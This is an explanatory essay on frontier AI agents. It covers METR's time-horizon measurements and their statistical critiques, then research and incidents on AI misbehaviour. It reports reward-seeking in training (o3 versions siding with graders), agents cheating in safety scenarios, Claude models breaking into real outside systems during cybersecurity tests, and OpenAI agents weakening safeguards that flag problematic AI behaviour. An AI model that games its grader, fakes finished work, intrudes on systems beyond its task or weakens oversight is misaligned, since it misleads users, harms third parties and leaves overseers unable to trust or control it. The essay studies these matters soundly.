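METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. The people in the comparison are new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day, so someone who already knew the project would probably be quicker.

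The horizon also doesn't show how much an agent's success varies between tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third every time, another third never, and the rest some of the time.

By 2026 the best models were apparently too capable for the test to measure reliably. In May, when METR added a result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In June, METR (2026) ran the newer Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to its ability. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, but it occasionally misinterpreted subtle instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success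 to focus on.

METR thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above another recent Claude model on tasks with checkable results. METR was uncertain but still thought 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Anthropic had the chance to edit that summary, though METR approved the final version.

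METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and added much longer tasks and some that require more judgement. In one, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the models are improving. METR rated the best recent test designs "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

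Statisticians have found problems with the time horizon as a unit. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that took people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose steadily with task length outside that range. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

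Measurements of how long tasks take humans are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A measured horizon of 16 hours could then be about 7 hours or 37. The estimated speed of progress, however, changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

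Performance in ordinary work seems to be much lower than on public tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam calculates that, at an 80 percent success rate, the horizons suggested by public test scores were 33 times as long as those based on data from inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those based on data from inside Google.

Naam is right that public tests use unusually tidy tasks, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the 80 percent threshold. If a quarter of the jobs people hand to agents are impossible with the information provided, no agent could complete 80 percent of them, however short. Hong (2026) gives simpler evidence in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

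### Acting for someone and sharing their aims

An agent that completes a long job alone may or may not want what its user wants, or want anything at all. People often run together three claims about agents that need different evidence:

- **It acts unaided.** It finishes a job without a person approving each step.
- **It departs from its instructions.** It does something its user has forbidden or clearly would not want.
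- **It has lasting goals of its own.** It works towards the same end in many different jobs, whoever is giving the instructions and even when this makes it worse at the job.

An accountant who works from home acts without help. One who invents a few receipts to finish by Friday isn't following instructions, but has no plan beyond Friday. One who took the job to divert money to a political cause has a lasting goal, and may follow every instruction until a chance comes to divert the money.

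OpenAI's and METR's results are strong evidence that agents can act unaided on well-specified technical tasks, but they are not evidence for either of the other claims.

### Pleasing the grader

Developers hope that reinforcement learning teaches a model to do its job well. The model could instead learn to work out what the grader (the scoring system) rewards and produce that. Researchers call this reward-seeking. The model's behaviour usually doesn't show which of the two it has learned, because in most cases the grader rewards what the user wants.

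*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then measured which it followed. Versions from later in the run sided more with the grader.

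The versions compared came from different stages of the same training run, so differences between models can't easily explain the change. This suggests that the training itself made the model more inclined to please its grader. But this was one run of an older model, with no safety training, so the result doesn't show how strong the tendency is in products people use.

Grading normally stops once a model is deployed. A reward-seeking model might still behave as if it were being graded, for instance by making unfinished work look complete. Its user would see a polished report and might never notice the missing part.

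*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of why such traits spread during training. It predicts that if developers use the same amount of computing on a wider variety of tasks, training will favour strategies that work on all of them, such as seeking reward.

For example, suppose a developer can train a model on 1,000 successful practice attempts. If they are all at one kind of task, a trick that works only on that task gets reinforced 1,000 times. If the developer spreads them evenly over 100 kinds of task, each specialised trick gets reinforced about ten times, but a habit of working out what the grader rewards could still be reinforced 1,000 times.

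This matters for superintelligence because companies may try to fix their models' weaknesses by training them on nearly every kind of paid work. If the prediction is right, that could make the models both broader and more reward-seeking. But doing what the user asked also works across all these tasks, provided the graders reward it accurately. Variety alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model learns to seek reward or to do what the user asked.

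### How often agents cheat

Models clearly do depart from what their users want, though at very different rates. In early December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes how often agents cheated across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
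| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The worst model cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best. Astra is one of the most capable models available, so greater ability doesn't have to mean more cheating. Google's two models also cheated at very different rates, which suggests that a company can change the rate a lot between models.

Even if an agent cheats in only 0.8 percent of jobs, the chance of at least one case in 100 independent jobs is about 55 percent. The real chance may be lower in everyday work, which may give agents less reason to cheat than a safety test does, but it could be higher if some models detect tests and behave better in them.

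Cheating is evidence that an agent departs from its instructions, but it is weak evidence that the agent has a lasting goal. The agent might cheat only to finish its current task, as the accountant with the receipts did.

### When tests reached real systems

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet.

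Anthropic (2026), in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, judged the models' behaviour misaligned. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything. Its assessment should be read with caution because it was assessing its own product, although it didn't excuse the models. The finding covers only those four incidents and leaves out a separate one that British government testers reported.

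It is hard to blame the models entirely, because their instructions were false. Someone told that a building was a film set might innocently break a window there, but a careful person would stop and check if the neighbours came out and shouted. Anthropic criticises the models for giving too little weight to such signs.

The incidents fit the pattern of an agent taking its assigned task too far, and they give little reason to think the models accessed those systems for any other purpose. This is only partly reassuring, because the outside organisations suffered real intrusions even though nobody involved intended harm.

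In October, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes. California has sued the company, alleging that OpenAI's agents escaped their testing environments in at least 80 incidents.

An agent that weakens a monitoring system may be trying to avoid supervision, but it may also have been removing an obstacle to its coding task, or have misunderstood what the system was for. The damage could be the same in each case, but the remedy would be different. Clearer instructions and narrower permissions might be enough for a careless agent, while one that was trying to avoid supervision would probably look for another way to avoid it.

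### What would show lasting goals

None of these results establishes that a model has lasting goals of its own. The reward-seeking study comes closest, because a preference for pleasing graders could affect a model's behaviour in every kind of job. The model wouldn't need to remember past jobs to keep this preference, since training would have stored it in the weights that every copy shares.

Researchers could test for lasting goals by giving one model hundreds of unrelated jobs, such as booking travel, repairing software and planning experiments. Each job would include a chance to gain something irrelevant to it, such as extra computing power or a way to avoid being switched off. Taking that chance would make the model do worse at the job and violate its instructions. Some jobs would give the model strong evidence that nobody was watching.

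It would be strong evidence of a lasting goal if the model kept taking the same thing for different users and after further training to stop it, even though this made it do the task less well. Carelessness or cheating would be the better explanation if it took different things in different jobs, or took something only when that helped with the task. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because a model with such a goal might detect the test and not act on the goal until later. Researchers would then need to examine the model's internal activity as well as its behaviour.

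Evidence on the other two claims would be easier to collect. Companies could give each new model the same set of research jobs, so that changes in what staff hand over wouldn't affect the results. They could also let independent auditors check a random sample of real jobs for cheating. That would show how often agents depart from their instructions in real work, where there are fewer signs of a test.
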